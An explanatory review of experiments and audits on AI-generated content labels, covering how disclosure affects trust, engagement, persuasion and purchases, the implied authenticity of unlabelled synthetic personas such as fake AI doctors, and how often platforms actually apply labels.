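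Disclosure labels show that a video is AI-generated, but not whether it is accurate. An AI avatar that correctly reads out a country's official vaccination schedule should get the same label as the AI-generated "Dr. John Valentine" wrongly recommending a hydrogen peroxide foot bath.

The label can still be evidence about whether a claim is true, but only if AI-generated posts and other posts are false at different rates. If 10% of health posts by people and 10% of AI-generated ones were false, the label should not change anyone's opinion of a claim. If 50% of the AI-generated ones were false, viewers would be right to become suspicious, but half of the labelled posts they doubted would still be true. A persona label only discredits the doctor, so a platform would need something else, such as a fact-check, to correct the claim about foot baths.

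### From the picture to the person

A persona label can discredit the doctor only if viewers apply it to the person, and evidence from profile photos suggests that they may apply it only to the picture. In December 2023, Long and colleagues showed 817 US adults professional-looking headshots described as social media profile pictures. Half of the participants saw real photographs, and half saw images of the same people made with Remini, an app that generates new portraits from a set of existing ones. The researchers independently varied the caption, either crediting a photography company or stating that an AI tool had generated the image from real photos of the person, so some participants saw a false caption.

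The AI caption lowered ratings of the photo's quality by 0.149 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the person's trustworthiness fell by 0.051 points on a nine-point scale, which is well within sampling error. The 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to +0.17, so a large average loss of trust is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The average may also hide differences between viewers. Participants who said they knew little about AI tended to rate both the labelled image and the person lower, while those who said they knew a lot tended to be more favourable. The researchers treat this as exploratory, and their only measure of knowledge was participants' self-ratings, given after judging the photos.

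The AI caption in this experiment mentioned "real photos of the person in the image", so participants had good reason to think that the person existed. A profile label on a synthetic persona means that the person does not exist, so the experiment does not show that people will go on trusting a persona once they know it is one. The result is more relevant to post labels, which also let viewers assume that the person is real.

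Mitrevska and colleagues used EEG, which measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, to test whether labels affect how people process a face as well as what they later report about it. A label that contradicted a face's true origin seemed to produce a stronger response in a signal associated with re-evaluating what one sees. The estimated difference was 0.17 microvolts, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.36, so there may have been no effect. A later signal, associated with emotional engagement, did not differ between labelled and unlabelled faces.

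That fits the idea that a label does not change the emotional response to a face, but the study had only 30 participants, and the researchers did not measure trust. They had also tried to select AI faces that people reliably recognised as artificial, which was true of only 82 of the 320 they started with, so participants could often see that "Made by a human" was wrong on an AI face. Viewers of a convincing persona would have little to check the label against.

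Who makes the disclosure may also matter. LeeYouk summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost others' trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. In the headshot experiment, the caption came from the survey rather than from the person in the photo. It is unclear how either result applies to a synthetic persona, because the disclosure comes from an operator viewers may never have heard of. Viewers might trust the operator more for being honest but still stop trusting the doctor.

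Distrust can extend to the publisher. In Adena and colleagues' study, participants who thought the news image was AI-generated rated The Conversation lower for accuracy, trustworthiness and quality, even when they had seen the real photograph. The researchers did not assign participants to hold that belief, so those who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to suspect AI.

The researchers tried to address this problem by using the random assignment of labels, and again found that believing the image was AI-generated lowered the outlet's ratings. Their method assumes that the label affected ratings only by changing what people believed about the image. This assumption may be wrong, because readers could also give the outlet credit for being open about its use of AI.

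### Suspicion and mixed settings

The finding that suspicion of AI lowers trust mainly in mixed settings comes from a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. As Joos and colleagues and Mitrevska and colleagues describe it, participants rated the profiles of Airbnb hosts. Humans had written all the profiles, but the researchers led participants to believe that AI had written some or all of them. Participants trusted hosts with supposedly AI-written profiles less when they thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing, but not when they thought AI had written every profile. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

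One plausible reason is that in a mixed set, people start to ask who wrote what, and a host who used AI compares badly with one who apparently made the effort to write. If every host uses AI, people can't judge any particular host by it. Instagram and Spotify are mixed settings, so a labeled persona should be at a disadvantage there, provided that people are thinking about who made the content.

Joos and colleagues tested how much people trust AI-rewritten posts when nothing prompts them to ask whether AI wrote them. They had two AI models rewrite six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 in several ways, then showed 214 people a mixture of originals and rewritten versions without labels. People trusted the two kinds of post almost equally, with the rewritten posts scoring 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.093 to 0.125).

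When the researchers later asked participants which posts were entirely human, 49% of the answers were right, 38% were wrong and the rest were "don't know". People tended to assume a human author, correctly identifying 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the rewritten ones. Those who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI gave the rewritten posts lower ratings, which is consistent with the Replicant Effect but is only a correlation.

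In one version, the researchers asked the AI models to add an idea that was not in the original. Participants rated those posts 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the models had only rewritten, although the human author had neither supplied nor checked the new idea. So without a label, the AI's involvement did not make the posts less trusted, and an invented idea may even have made them more trusted. However, a person had drafted these posts, and a synthetic persona involves a much larger deception.

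Together, the two experiments suggest that a label may lower trust partly by making people suspicious, and that suspicious people are not good at telling who deserves trust. Joos and colleagues cite later work by Jakesch's group, in which more than 4,600 participants across six experiments could not reliably distinguish AI-generated self-descriptions from human ones. A label could therefore also make people distrust some real people.

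### Labels on whole profiles

Nearly all of this evidence concerns posts, images or articles. Of the two experiments closest to testing profiles, one used a profile picture and the other used the text of a host's profile, and both profiles belonged to real people. No participants were told that the person presented to them did not exist, which is what a profile label on a synthetic persona is supposed to convey.

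A profile label might work better than the news experiment suggests, because followers can see it many times. If each viewing corrected 11% of the people who were still deceived, ten viewings would correct 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. The true figure is surely lower, since people who ignore a label once are likely to ignore it again. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect as people get used to them.

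Virtual influencers are the closest real-world comparison, because many of their viewers already know they are artificial. Chaudhry and colleagues cite a finding by Arsenyan and Mirowska that disclosing an influencer's virtual status affects trust and the intention to buy. They also cite studies describing parasocial connections (one-sided emotional bonds) with virtual influencers. So it seems possible to know that Lil Miquela does not exist and still feel attached to her, much as readers do to characters in novels.

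Viewers responded less favourably to virtual influencers than to human ones in the YouTube comments that Chaudhry and colleagues collected, but two thirds of the comments on virtual influencers were still positive. About 12.5% were negative, compared with 6.7% for the human influencers, and 6.2% criticised the influencers' authenticity, compared with 3.7%. The study compared only three pairs of influencers, so differences in their videos or audiences could easily explain the gap. The comments also exclude viewers who stopped watching after learning that an influencer was artificial.

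## Do labels change what people do?

Someone who has read the label on an AI-generated doctor can still like the video, accept the advice and order the supplements. Researchers have studied all of these responses, but mostly by asking people what they would do, which may not match what they actually do. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments, with 53,977 participants, comparing AI communicators with human ones. AI was less effective at changing people's intentions, but Huang and Wang found no difference in behaviour. An experiment that measures only intentions may therefore find a penalty for AI that would not appear in behaviour.

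### Likes, comments and shares

The largest study of real behaviour, *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), examined how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. It covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, posts that people knew to be AI-made received 7 to 8% fewer likes, and about 7% less engagement when comments and shares are included.

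In a before-and-after comparison, any other change on TikTok in the same period can look like an effect of the label. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* instead describes the comparison as one between posts with a disclosure and comparable posts without one. Those two groups may differ in more than the label. Both descriptions could be right if the researchers compared how much each group changed, which would reduce both problems.

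It is also unclear whether likes dropped because each viewer was less likely to press the button or because TikTok showed the posts to fewer viewers. Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers decide who sees what. Carney and colleagues ran eight experiments, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance, and disclosure reduced engagement there too. So at least part of the effect seems to come from the viewers.

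Carney and colleagues attribute the drop to the label weakening the parasocial connection between viewer and creator. Participants thought that creators who disclosed AI use had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The researchers also tested some rival explanations and concluded that doubts about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI did not cause the drop.

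The best evidence that perceived effort matters comes from an experiment that varied how demanding the AI tool sounded. Sherlock Communications reports that when the disclosure mentioned Photoshop's neural filters instead of just AI, participants thought the creator had worked harder, and the loss of parasocial connection disappeared. This is more convincing than a correlation between effort and connection. But mentioning Photoshop may also have suggested that a person had edited a real photo, so effort may not fully explain the result.

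It is unclear how this applies to synthetic personas. The creators in the study were people who had used AI, and viewers could still feel some connection with them after the disclosure. A profile label on a persona leaves no such person to connect with, so it could do much more damage. But fans of Lil Miquela already know that she is artificial, so a label gives them no reason to be disappointed. Science Says cautions that the effect might not apply to influencers and accounts whose audience expects AI. Its only example involving personas is the fashion magazine SheerLux, whose video introducing its new AI avatars got about half the magazine's usual engagement. That is only one post, and viewers may react differently to an announcement about AI than to an ordinary fashion video.

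### Why the engagement studies disagree

An experiment on Instagram profiles found much larger effects than the TikTok study. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 325 people for one online experiment and 371 for another. Participants saw profiles with visual content that the researchers had labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the loss of emotional engagement relative to the human-created label:

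| Content | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | about 24 points lower | about 46 points lower |
| Informative, such as a product explanation | about 13 points lower | about 27 points lower |

Participants were also less willing to like and share content with either AI label. Some saw the label only after viewing emotional content, which reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced content by about 13 points but did not reduce it for AI-generated content. Wessel suggests that people who learn late that a post was entirely AI-generated may feel deceived.

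These figures measure how people said they felt, so they are not directly comparable with a 7% drop in likes. The comparison group also makes the effect look larger than it would be on a platform. Seeger and colleagues compared AI labels with labels crediting a human, whereas the alternative on Instagram is usually no label. Some of the gap may come from the human label making posts more appealing.

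Attention probably matters even more, since many TikTok users will scroll past the label. If only one viewer in five noticed it (an invented figure), a 7.5% average drop in likes would mean a drop of about 37% among those who did. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's figures, only around 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. If "engaged" means tapped, many more people could have read the labels.

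Several other experiments found little or no effect on engagement. The labels in the study by Gamage and colleagues changed what people believed about the images, but Sherlock Communications reports no significant change in participants' willingness to like, comment or share. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues were about as willing to engage with images that had more detailed labels as with images that had less detailed ones. This suggests only that adding detail to a label does little to reduce engagement.

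*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels slightly reduced people's stated likelihood of sharing or liking a post. The reductions were 0.15 standard deviations for sharing and 0.17 for liking in the first experiment, and 0.11 and 0.09 in the second. The effect on commenting was not significant in either experiment. Gamage and colleagues reported a null result, but they could easily have missed effects this small, because only about 83 of their 911 participants saw no label if the groups were roughly equal in size.

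Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure instead increased engagement, though it lowered perceived quality. Curiosity might explain the increase, which would then probably fade as labels became common.

Vague labels may put people off more than clear ones. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 760 people, using simulated feeds from TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Ambiguous labels made people avoid content, which the researchers attribute to the discomfort of conflicting information. Spotify's "Likely AI Persona" and the Chinese label for possibly AI-generated posts are deliberately uncertain. They might reduce an account's engagement more than a definite label would, although a platform that is unsure has good reason to say so.

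In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied an online video platform that introduced a disclosure policy. They compared how engagement changed after the policy in categories with a lot of AI-generated content and in categories with little. The difference between those changes is the policy's effect if both kinds of category would otherwise have followed the same trend. Plays and likes for AI-generated videos generally fell, but labelled AI videos received more engagement than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform had applied the label.

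Li and colleagues suggest that an explicit label relieves viewers' distrust. Popular creators may also have been more likely to label their videos, or the platform may have checked popular videos first. The researchers call their findings preliminary and plan further work on these problems. Their result doesn't contradict the TikTok study, because a labelled AI video can do worse than it would have before the policy and still do better than an AI video whose creator seems to be hiding something.

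### How a label can reduce reach without a demotion rule

A recommender that rewards likes will show a post to fewer people if a label makes viewers less likely to like it, even if the platform does not intend this. Instagram promises that a labelled persona stays eligible for recommendation, but the persona's posts still compete with other posts on predicted engagement.

In a hypothetical example, a platform shows a post to 1,000 people, 10% of viewers like it, and each like leads the ranker to show it to nine more people. The first 1,000 views produce 100 likes and therefore 900 more views, which produce 810 more, and so on. The total is 1,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 10,000 views. If a label lowers the like rate by 7.5%, from 10% to 9.25%, each round is 0.8325 times as large as the one before it. The total is then 1,000 / (1 − 0.8325), or about 5,970 views, which is about 40% fewer than without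 the label.

The loss depends heavily on how many more views the ranker gives a post for each like. If each like brought five more views instead of nine, the post would get 2,000 views without the label and about 1,860 with it, a loss of only 7%. A post that is close to going viral loses the most, because it relies on many rounds of recommendation. If all the competing posts carried the same label, the label would not put any of them behind the others.

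The TikTok study is some evidence that the real loss is closer to 7% than to 40%. In the example with nine views per like, total likes fall by 45%, because fewer people see the post and fewer of them like it. Carney and colleagues found a drop of only 7 to 8%. If that figure counts all the likes a post received, then either the ranker amplified the label's effect very little or the label hardly changed the like rate. With nine views per like, a 0.8% fall in the like rate would be enough to reduce total likes by 7.5%.

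Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, provide the best platform data on the link between engagement and reach. They studied one channel of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, where AI-generated videos made up about 30% of uploads. They matched 47,288 pairs of viewings in which similar users watched AI and human videos by similar creators. Viewings of the AI videos were 7.6 percentage points less likely to last seven seconds, or to the end of a shorter video, and viewers were also less likely to finish them.

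The recommender then showed the AI videos less. In 178,854 matched pairs, the AI video typically received 59 fewer showings in its first 31 days and got most of its exposure about two days sooner. When viewers' relative interest in AI videos rose, the videos' relative exposure rose too, even after the researchers accounted for the number of AI videos. This is consistent with a recommender that responds to engagement.

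People also saw fewer AI videos when the recommender relied on the behaviour of users in general than when it relied on each person's own behaviour. A recommender based on individual behaviour could still show a persona whose label upset most viewers to the people who had enjoyed its earlier posts.

But Shi and colleagues did not test a visible label. They identified the AI videos from data that the platform's AI tool embeds in a file, and viewers may have just found the videos dull. The TikTok study connects labels to likes, and the Chinese study connects engagement to exposure, but neither measures whether labelling a video reduces its reach. Labels have not cleared TikTok of AI content. Tubefilter (2026) cites a finding by the video-editing company Kapwing that more than half of the posts recommended to new accounts were low-effort AI videos, though creators may have left many of these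 unlabelled.

If a label does reduce reach, it prevents some deception that the earlier estimates did not count. With a label that corrected 11% of deceived viewers, the example persona still deceived about 536,000 people. If the label also cut the persona's reach by 7%, that number would fall to about 498,000.

### Persuasion by text and chatbots

A label can make people less willing to like a message without making it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Participants then read an argument for that policy, written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote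 it. Then they measured support again.

The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The change was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than without a label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label made no detectable difference. Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the effect by only about 18%. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author, so few had overlooked it.

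Two features of the experiment may have kept the label's effect small. The label described the model as an expert, which Instagram's profile label does not do. Also, only 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, while 31% already thought AI had. The audience of a convincing persona is much less likely to suspect AI, so more of them would learn something from a label.

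Labeling a live chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner during it identified the chatbot as AI. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the result does not settle whether labels help in feeds, where people may not know who or what made a post.

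A third group also learned from their card that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this goal. The card quoted the instructions. With this disclosure, the chatbot moved opinions by only 6.3 points, about half as much. Participants also rated the campaign behind the chatbot less favourably and supported stronger penalties for it. Because the card contained several pieces of information, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

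For a synthetic persona, the equivalent might be a notice that the account exists to sell supplements. Neither Instagram's label nor Spotify's badge includes such a notice. Information about a speaker's slant may have a similar effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who were led to see a chatbot as biased were less likely to call it persuasive.

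The closest evidence on personas comes from experiments in which some people think they are talking to a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they perceived it as human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite this as evidence that persuasion is similar whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), which studied COVID-19 conspiracy theories, found a difference. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the study's 554 participants changed their beliefs more when they thought they were interacting with a human.

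In both studies the AI argued against false beliefs, whereas many of the AI doctors spread them. Still, the second result suggests that a persona may gain some influence by passing as human, and that a label could remove some of that influence. How much it removes probably depends on what the message relies on to persuade. A policy argument full of evidence can be persuasive no matter who wrote it, while the case for the foot bath that "Dr. John Valentine" recommends rests mostly on his supposed medical degree.

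### Warnings on deepfake videos

A fake video of a confession is an even clearer case, because it gives no reason to believe the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people ignore such a video when warned that it is fake. In one experiment, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% of viewers judged the official guilty because of the video. Among people who first read that the video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did. The figure was 10.4% in a control group that saw a version with the incriminating words obscured, so the warning removed only about half of the video's influence.

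In another experiment, participants watched a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. A warning lowered the share who believed the confession because of the video from 87.5% to 56.0%. Thirty of the people who saw the warning said they believed the video was fake, but half of them still relied on it to conclude that the influencer was guilty.

The setting may exaggerate this effect. The official, the influencer and the scandals were all invented, and participants may have treated the video as part of a story they were supposed to accept, just as a viewer can say that a film character committed a murder while knowing that the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

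*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning on a larger sample, with a video that more closely resembles a synthetic persona. In the video, an AI-generated woman claimed to have seen a local politician drive away from a hit-and-run. Of 1,250 UK participants, 1,004 watched the video and the rest only read about the crash. Half of the viewers received a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was therefore likely to be false. They were less inclined to blame the politician than unwarned viewers were, but more inclined than participants who had not seen the video.

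This story was fictional too, so the same doubt applies. But the warning was stronger than any platform's profile label. It appeared for at least five seconds before the video, and it cast doubt on the claim as well as the speaker. An "AI-generated profile" label casts doubt only on the speaker, so it would probably leave more of a false doctor's influence intact.

Deepfakes of real politicians seem to have a similar effect. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which such videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

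This shows a limit of the formula in the first section, which counts viewers as corrected once they know the persona is artificial, even though some of them will still believe what the persona told them.

### Buying

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early experiment on disclosure and buying, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not say they were chatbots sold about as much as proficient human workers. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by nearly 80%.

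This result may differ from the policy chatbot's partly because these customers could mistake an unlabeled caller for a human, and partly because they could hang up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, so their experiment could not show whether a label makes people leave at the start. Customers in 2019 were also much less used to talking to AI, so the effect might be smaller now.

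A more recent field experiment found that a label can help at one stage of a purchase and hurt at another. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues studied 152,634 users of a car-buying site in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. The site showed some shoppers a summary of other customers' reviews. The researchers varied whether the summary included weaknesses as well as strengths, and whether its label credited AI, a human editor or nobody.

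Shoppers asked for a dealer appointment in 2.97% of cases when a balanced summary had an AI label, compared with 2.51% when it had no label. But with the label, the purchase rate fell from about 0.10% to 0.05%. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 38 purchases with the label and 70 without it. When the summary contained only strengths, the label slightly reduced appointment requests and left the purchase rate at about 0.12%.

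Choi and colleagues think shoppers trusted the AI label because they assumed the AI had processed a large number of reviews. This trust made the strengths more interesting and the weaknesses more alarming, and the weaknesses mattered more when people had to commit about $62,000. If that is right, the label reduced sales by making the summary more credible, whereas a label on an invented doctor should make the doctor less credible. The experiment still shows the risk of judging labels by clicks or enquiries, since either measure would have suggested that the AI label helped sales.

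Advertisers have some evidence that labels do little harm. TV Tech's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports a test of four labelling approaches with 900 US respondents. The labels made people more aware that AI had created the advertisements, but no measure of performance declined. The researchers limited this conclusion to well-made advertisements. The finding also came from survey respondents, and people who already know a brand have a reason to buy from it whether or not the actor in its advertisement is real.

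"Dr. Marlon Campbell" has no such brand. People may buy the supplements because they think a doctor recommends them, which would make these buyers more like the customers in the 2019 sales calls. If they noticed a label, the account could lose many of its sales. The loss would probably be smaller than 80%, though, because a spoken announcement that the caller is a chatbot is much harder to miss than a line of text beside an account's name.

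## What happens to personas that carry no label?

A label could reduce sales for "Dr. Marlon Campbell", but it could also help a fake doctor without one. Viewers who know that Instagram labels AI-generated people may assume that an unlabelled profile shows a real person, which is known as the implied authenticity effect. The harm depends on how much viewers infer from a missing label and how many personas go unlabelled.

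### What a missing label should tell viewers

Suppose a niche has 100 human accounts and 100 synthetic personas, and the platform labels 30 of the personas and none of the humans. Of the 170 accounts without a label, 100 are human, so an unlabelled account has a 59% chance of being human. The chance would be 50% if the platform labelled nobody, so a missing label is only weak evidence that an account is human. If the platform labels 90 of the personas, the chance rises to 100/110, or 91%.

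More generally, if a share *s* of accounts is synthetic and the platform labels a share *q* of those, an unlabelled account is human with probability (1 − *s*) / (1 − *sq*). The answer depends heavily on how common personas are in the niche:

| Human share of accounts | No labels | 30% of personas labelled | 60% labelled | 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 22% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 71% | 91% |
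| 90% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

Labelling more personas gives viewers more reason to believe in each one left unlabelled, but it still reduces deception overall. Someone who trusted every unlabelled account in the 200-account niche would fall for 70 personas at 30% coverage and 10 at 90%.

The personas that escape labelling are unlikely to be a random selection, though. Lil Miquela's makers have little reason to avoid a label, while someone selling supplements through an invented doctor has a strong one. Suppose that 80 of the 100 personas are openly artificial influencers, 90% of them labelled, and the other 20 are fake experts, 10% of them labelled. Overall coverage is then 74%, but 18 of the 26 unlabelled personas are fake experts. For a viewer judging a supplement seller, the relevant figure is the 10% coverage among fake experts. If half of such sellers' accounts are human, an unlabelled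 one has only a 53% chance of being human, and even a human seller may not be a doctor.

### From implied truth to implied authenticity

The idea that a missing label can mislead people comes from research on fact-checks. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when they attached warnings to some false news headlines, people rated headlines without warnings as more accurate. A headline may lack a warning because fact-checkers approved it or because they never looked at it, and people seem to favour the first explanation. When the researchers also marked some headlines as verified, the effect went away.

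In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) convert Pennycook's results to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, a warning lowered a headline's rating by about 0.032, while headlines without warnings gained about 0.011. More prominent warnings in a second experiment made both effects larger, and the gain was still about a third of the loss.

Later research has not always found this kind of spillover. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines and found no increase in belief in the unlabelled ones. Labels could also make people more suspicious of unlabelled content by reminding them that fakes exist. Hoes and colleagues tested three ways of countering misinformation and found that they also made people more suspicious of true information. An experiment can therefore find no spillover either because people ignore missing labels or because greater trust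 and greater suspicion cancel out.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the most direct test with AI labels. In April 2025 they recruited 877 German Instagram users and showed each twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six posts had real news photographs. The other six had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures that had circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random for each person, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

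The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of the pictures that carried it by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations, on a scale from 0 ("definitely not authentic") to 1 ("definitely authentic"). The "Misleading" label lowered ratings by 0.093, so the stronger wording made no detectable difference. Seeing labels on some pictures raised ratings of the unlabelled ones by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100). This spillover is about one-fifth as large as the direct effect.

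Not all of the spillover is harmful, because the unlabelled pictures included the six real photographs, which people were right to trust more. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, real photographs gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two gains was not significant either. The experiment therefore shows that labels make unlabelled pictures more believable overall, but doesn't establish this effect for unlabelled AI pictures alone.

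Participants also inferred much less from a missing label than they could have. Six of the 12 pictures were real, so with three of the fakes labelled, six of the remaining nine were real. Someone who knew this should have raised the probability that an unlabelled picture was real by 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%, but the average rating rose by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison is rough, because participants didn't know how many pictures were fake or how many fakes had labels, and they could also judge the pictures themselves.

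Despite its Instagram design, the experiment did not closely resemble an encounter with a synthetic persona, because the researchers blurred the account names and profile pictures and asked about events rather than people. A viewer might pay more attention to a missing label when judging whether a doctor is a real person. The sample was also young and skilled at using the internet. Only about 2% of participants were 55 or older, so the results are weak evidence of how older people interpret a missing label.

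### When people take a missing label to mean "true"

Another experiment suggests that people may draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label, as well as a weak one. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, to 1,354 people from the US and the EU. Half the pictures were AI-generated, and half the claims with each kind of picture were true, so neither a label nor its absence indicated whether a claim was true.

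Participants treated the absence of a label as information anyway. The labels made people more sceptical of both true and false claims with AI pictures, but also more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. People who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false. On a standard measure where zero means guessing, they scored 0.41 and the control group scored 0.47, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

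The researchers suggest that people may have expected the platform to label everything false. Alternatively, the labels may have drawn attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as real photographs with a misleading caption. Either way, an unlabelled fake doctor could benefit if viewers take the missing label as a sign that the doctor is real and the advice is sound.

To test the effect of unreliable labelling, the researchers showed one group 24 posts, four with wrong labels and four with missing labels. People in this group still relied on the labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people who are used to seeing labels are more likely to believe misinformation with an unlabelled AI picture. The group did worse on false claims with AI pictures than a group whose AI pictures were all labelled, but this could simply be because a third of those pictures lacked a helpful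 warning. Comparing the unlabelled AI pictures with the same pictures in the control group would give more convincing evidence.

Many participants already doubted that the labels were complete. In the group where every AI picture had a label, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without one. The question itself may have suggested this to them, but such doubt would help explain why Pawelczyk's participants inferred so little from a missing label.

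### How much AI content has a label

Some auditors upload AI content and check whether platforms label it. Indicator has done this twice, most recently for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Others collect existing posts and judge which are AI-generated, as the research group AI Forensics did for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025). *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the company Resemble AI's audit of advertisements.

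| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, June 2025 | AI posts among the top search results for common hashtags | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 AI posts uploaded to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI files uploaded to the same five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
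| Rijsbosch and colleagues, late August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found with keywords such as "war" and "flood" | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 21 September 2026 | 59 uploads of files from ten AI tools | 61% |
| Resemble AI, reported by Rijo in October 2026 | 3,379 Facebook and Instagram ad files flagged as containing AI media | 0.06% |

The upload tests should be easy for platforms, because the auditors don't remove any markers that the AI tools add. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried a marker that free tools could detect. Platforms still missed many of them, partly because they don't all read each other's markers. According to the standards body IPTC, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images in Indicator's March test that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

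Instagram's labelling seems to have improved a lot between March and September. In March it labelled 15 of Indicator's 105 uploads, which were made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September it labelled 14 of 17 files in a test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, including all five made with those companies' tools. Five files is a small sample, but such a large change is unlikely to be luck.

In a larger sample of 10,722 posts, however, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest. If the same were true of the September uploads, Instagram's visible coverage would be about 49% instead of 82%.

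The Washington Post found the same problem in October 2025, when it uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. The AI Incident Database records that only YouTube disclosed the video's origin, and only in the description. All eight platforms also removed the marker that identified the video as synthetic. If someone downloaded it from one of them and posted it elsewhere, the next platform would have less evidence that it was synthetic.

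Label coverage was lower in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample of posts already in circulation. They examined 500 posts by hand, and only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they found through keywords about politics, conflict and similar subjects had a platform label. Labels were much more common on AI posts found through keywords such as "madewithai". People who advertise their use of AI are probably more willing to label it, which fits the concern that the most deceptive accounts are the least likely to have a label.

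The real figure for convincing fakes could be higher or lower than 33%, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it. Five posts that they did not classify as AI-generated had an AI label. The percentage of posts can also differ from the percentage of views. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views but a mean of 8 million, so a few posts received most of the views, and how often viewers saw a label depends largely on whether those few had one.

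Rijsbosch and colleagues defined deepfakes using the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, which cover depictions of someone who "can plausibly exist". The wording of the AI Act leaves the legal status of personas unclear, but under the guidelines, a realistic video of the invented "Dr. John Valentine" would probably be a deepfake, and anyone who made it for business would have to disclose that.

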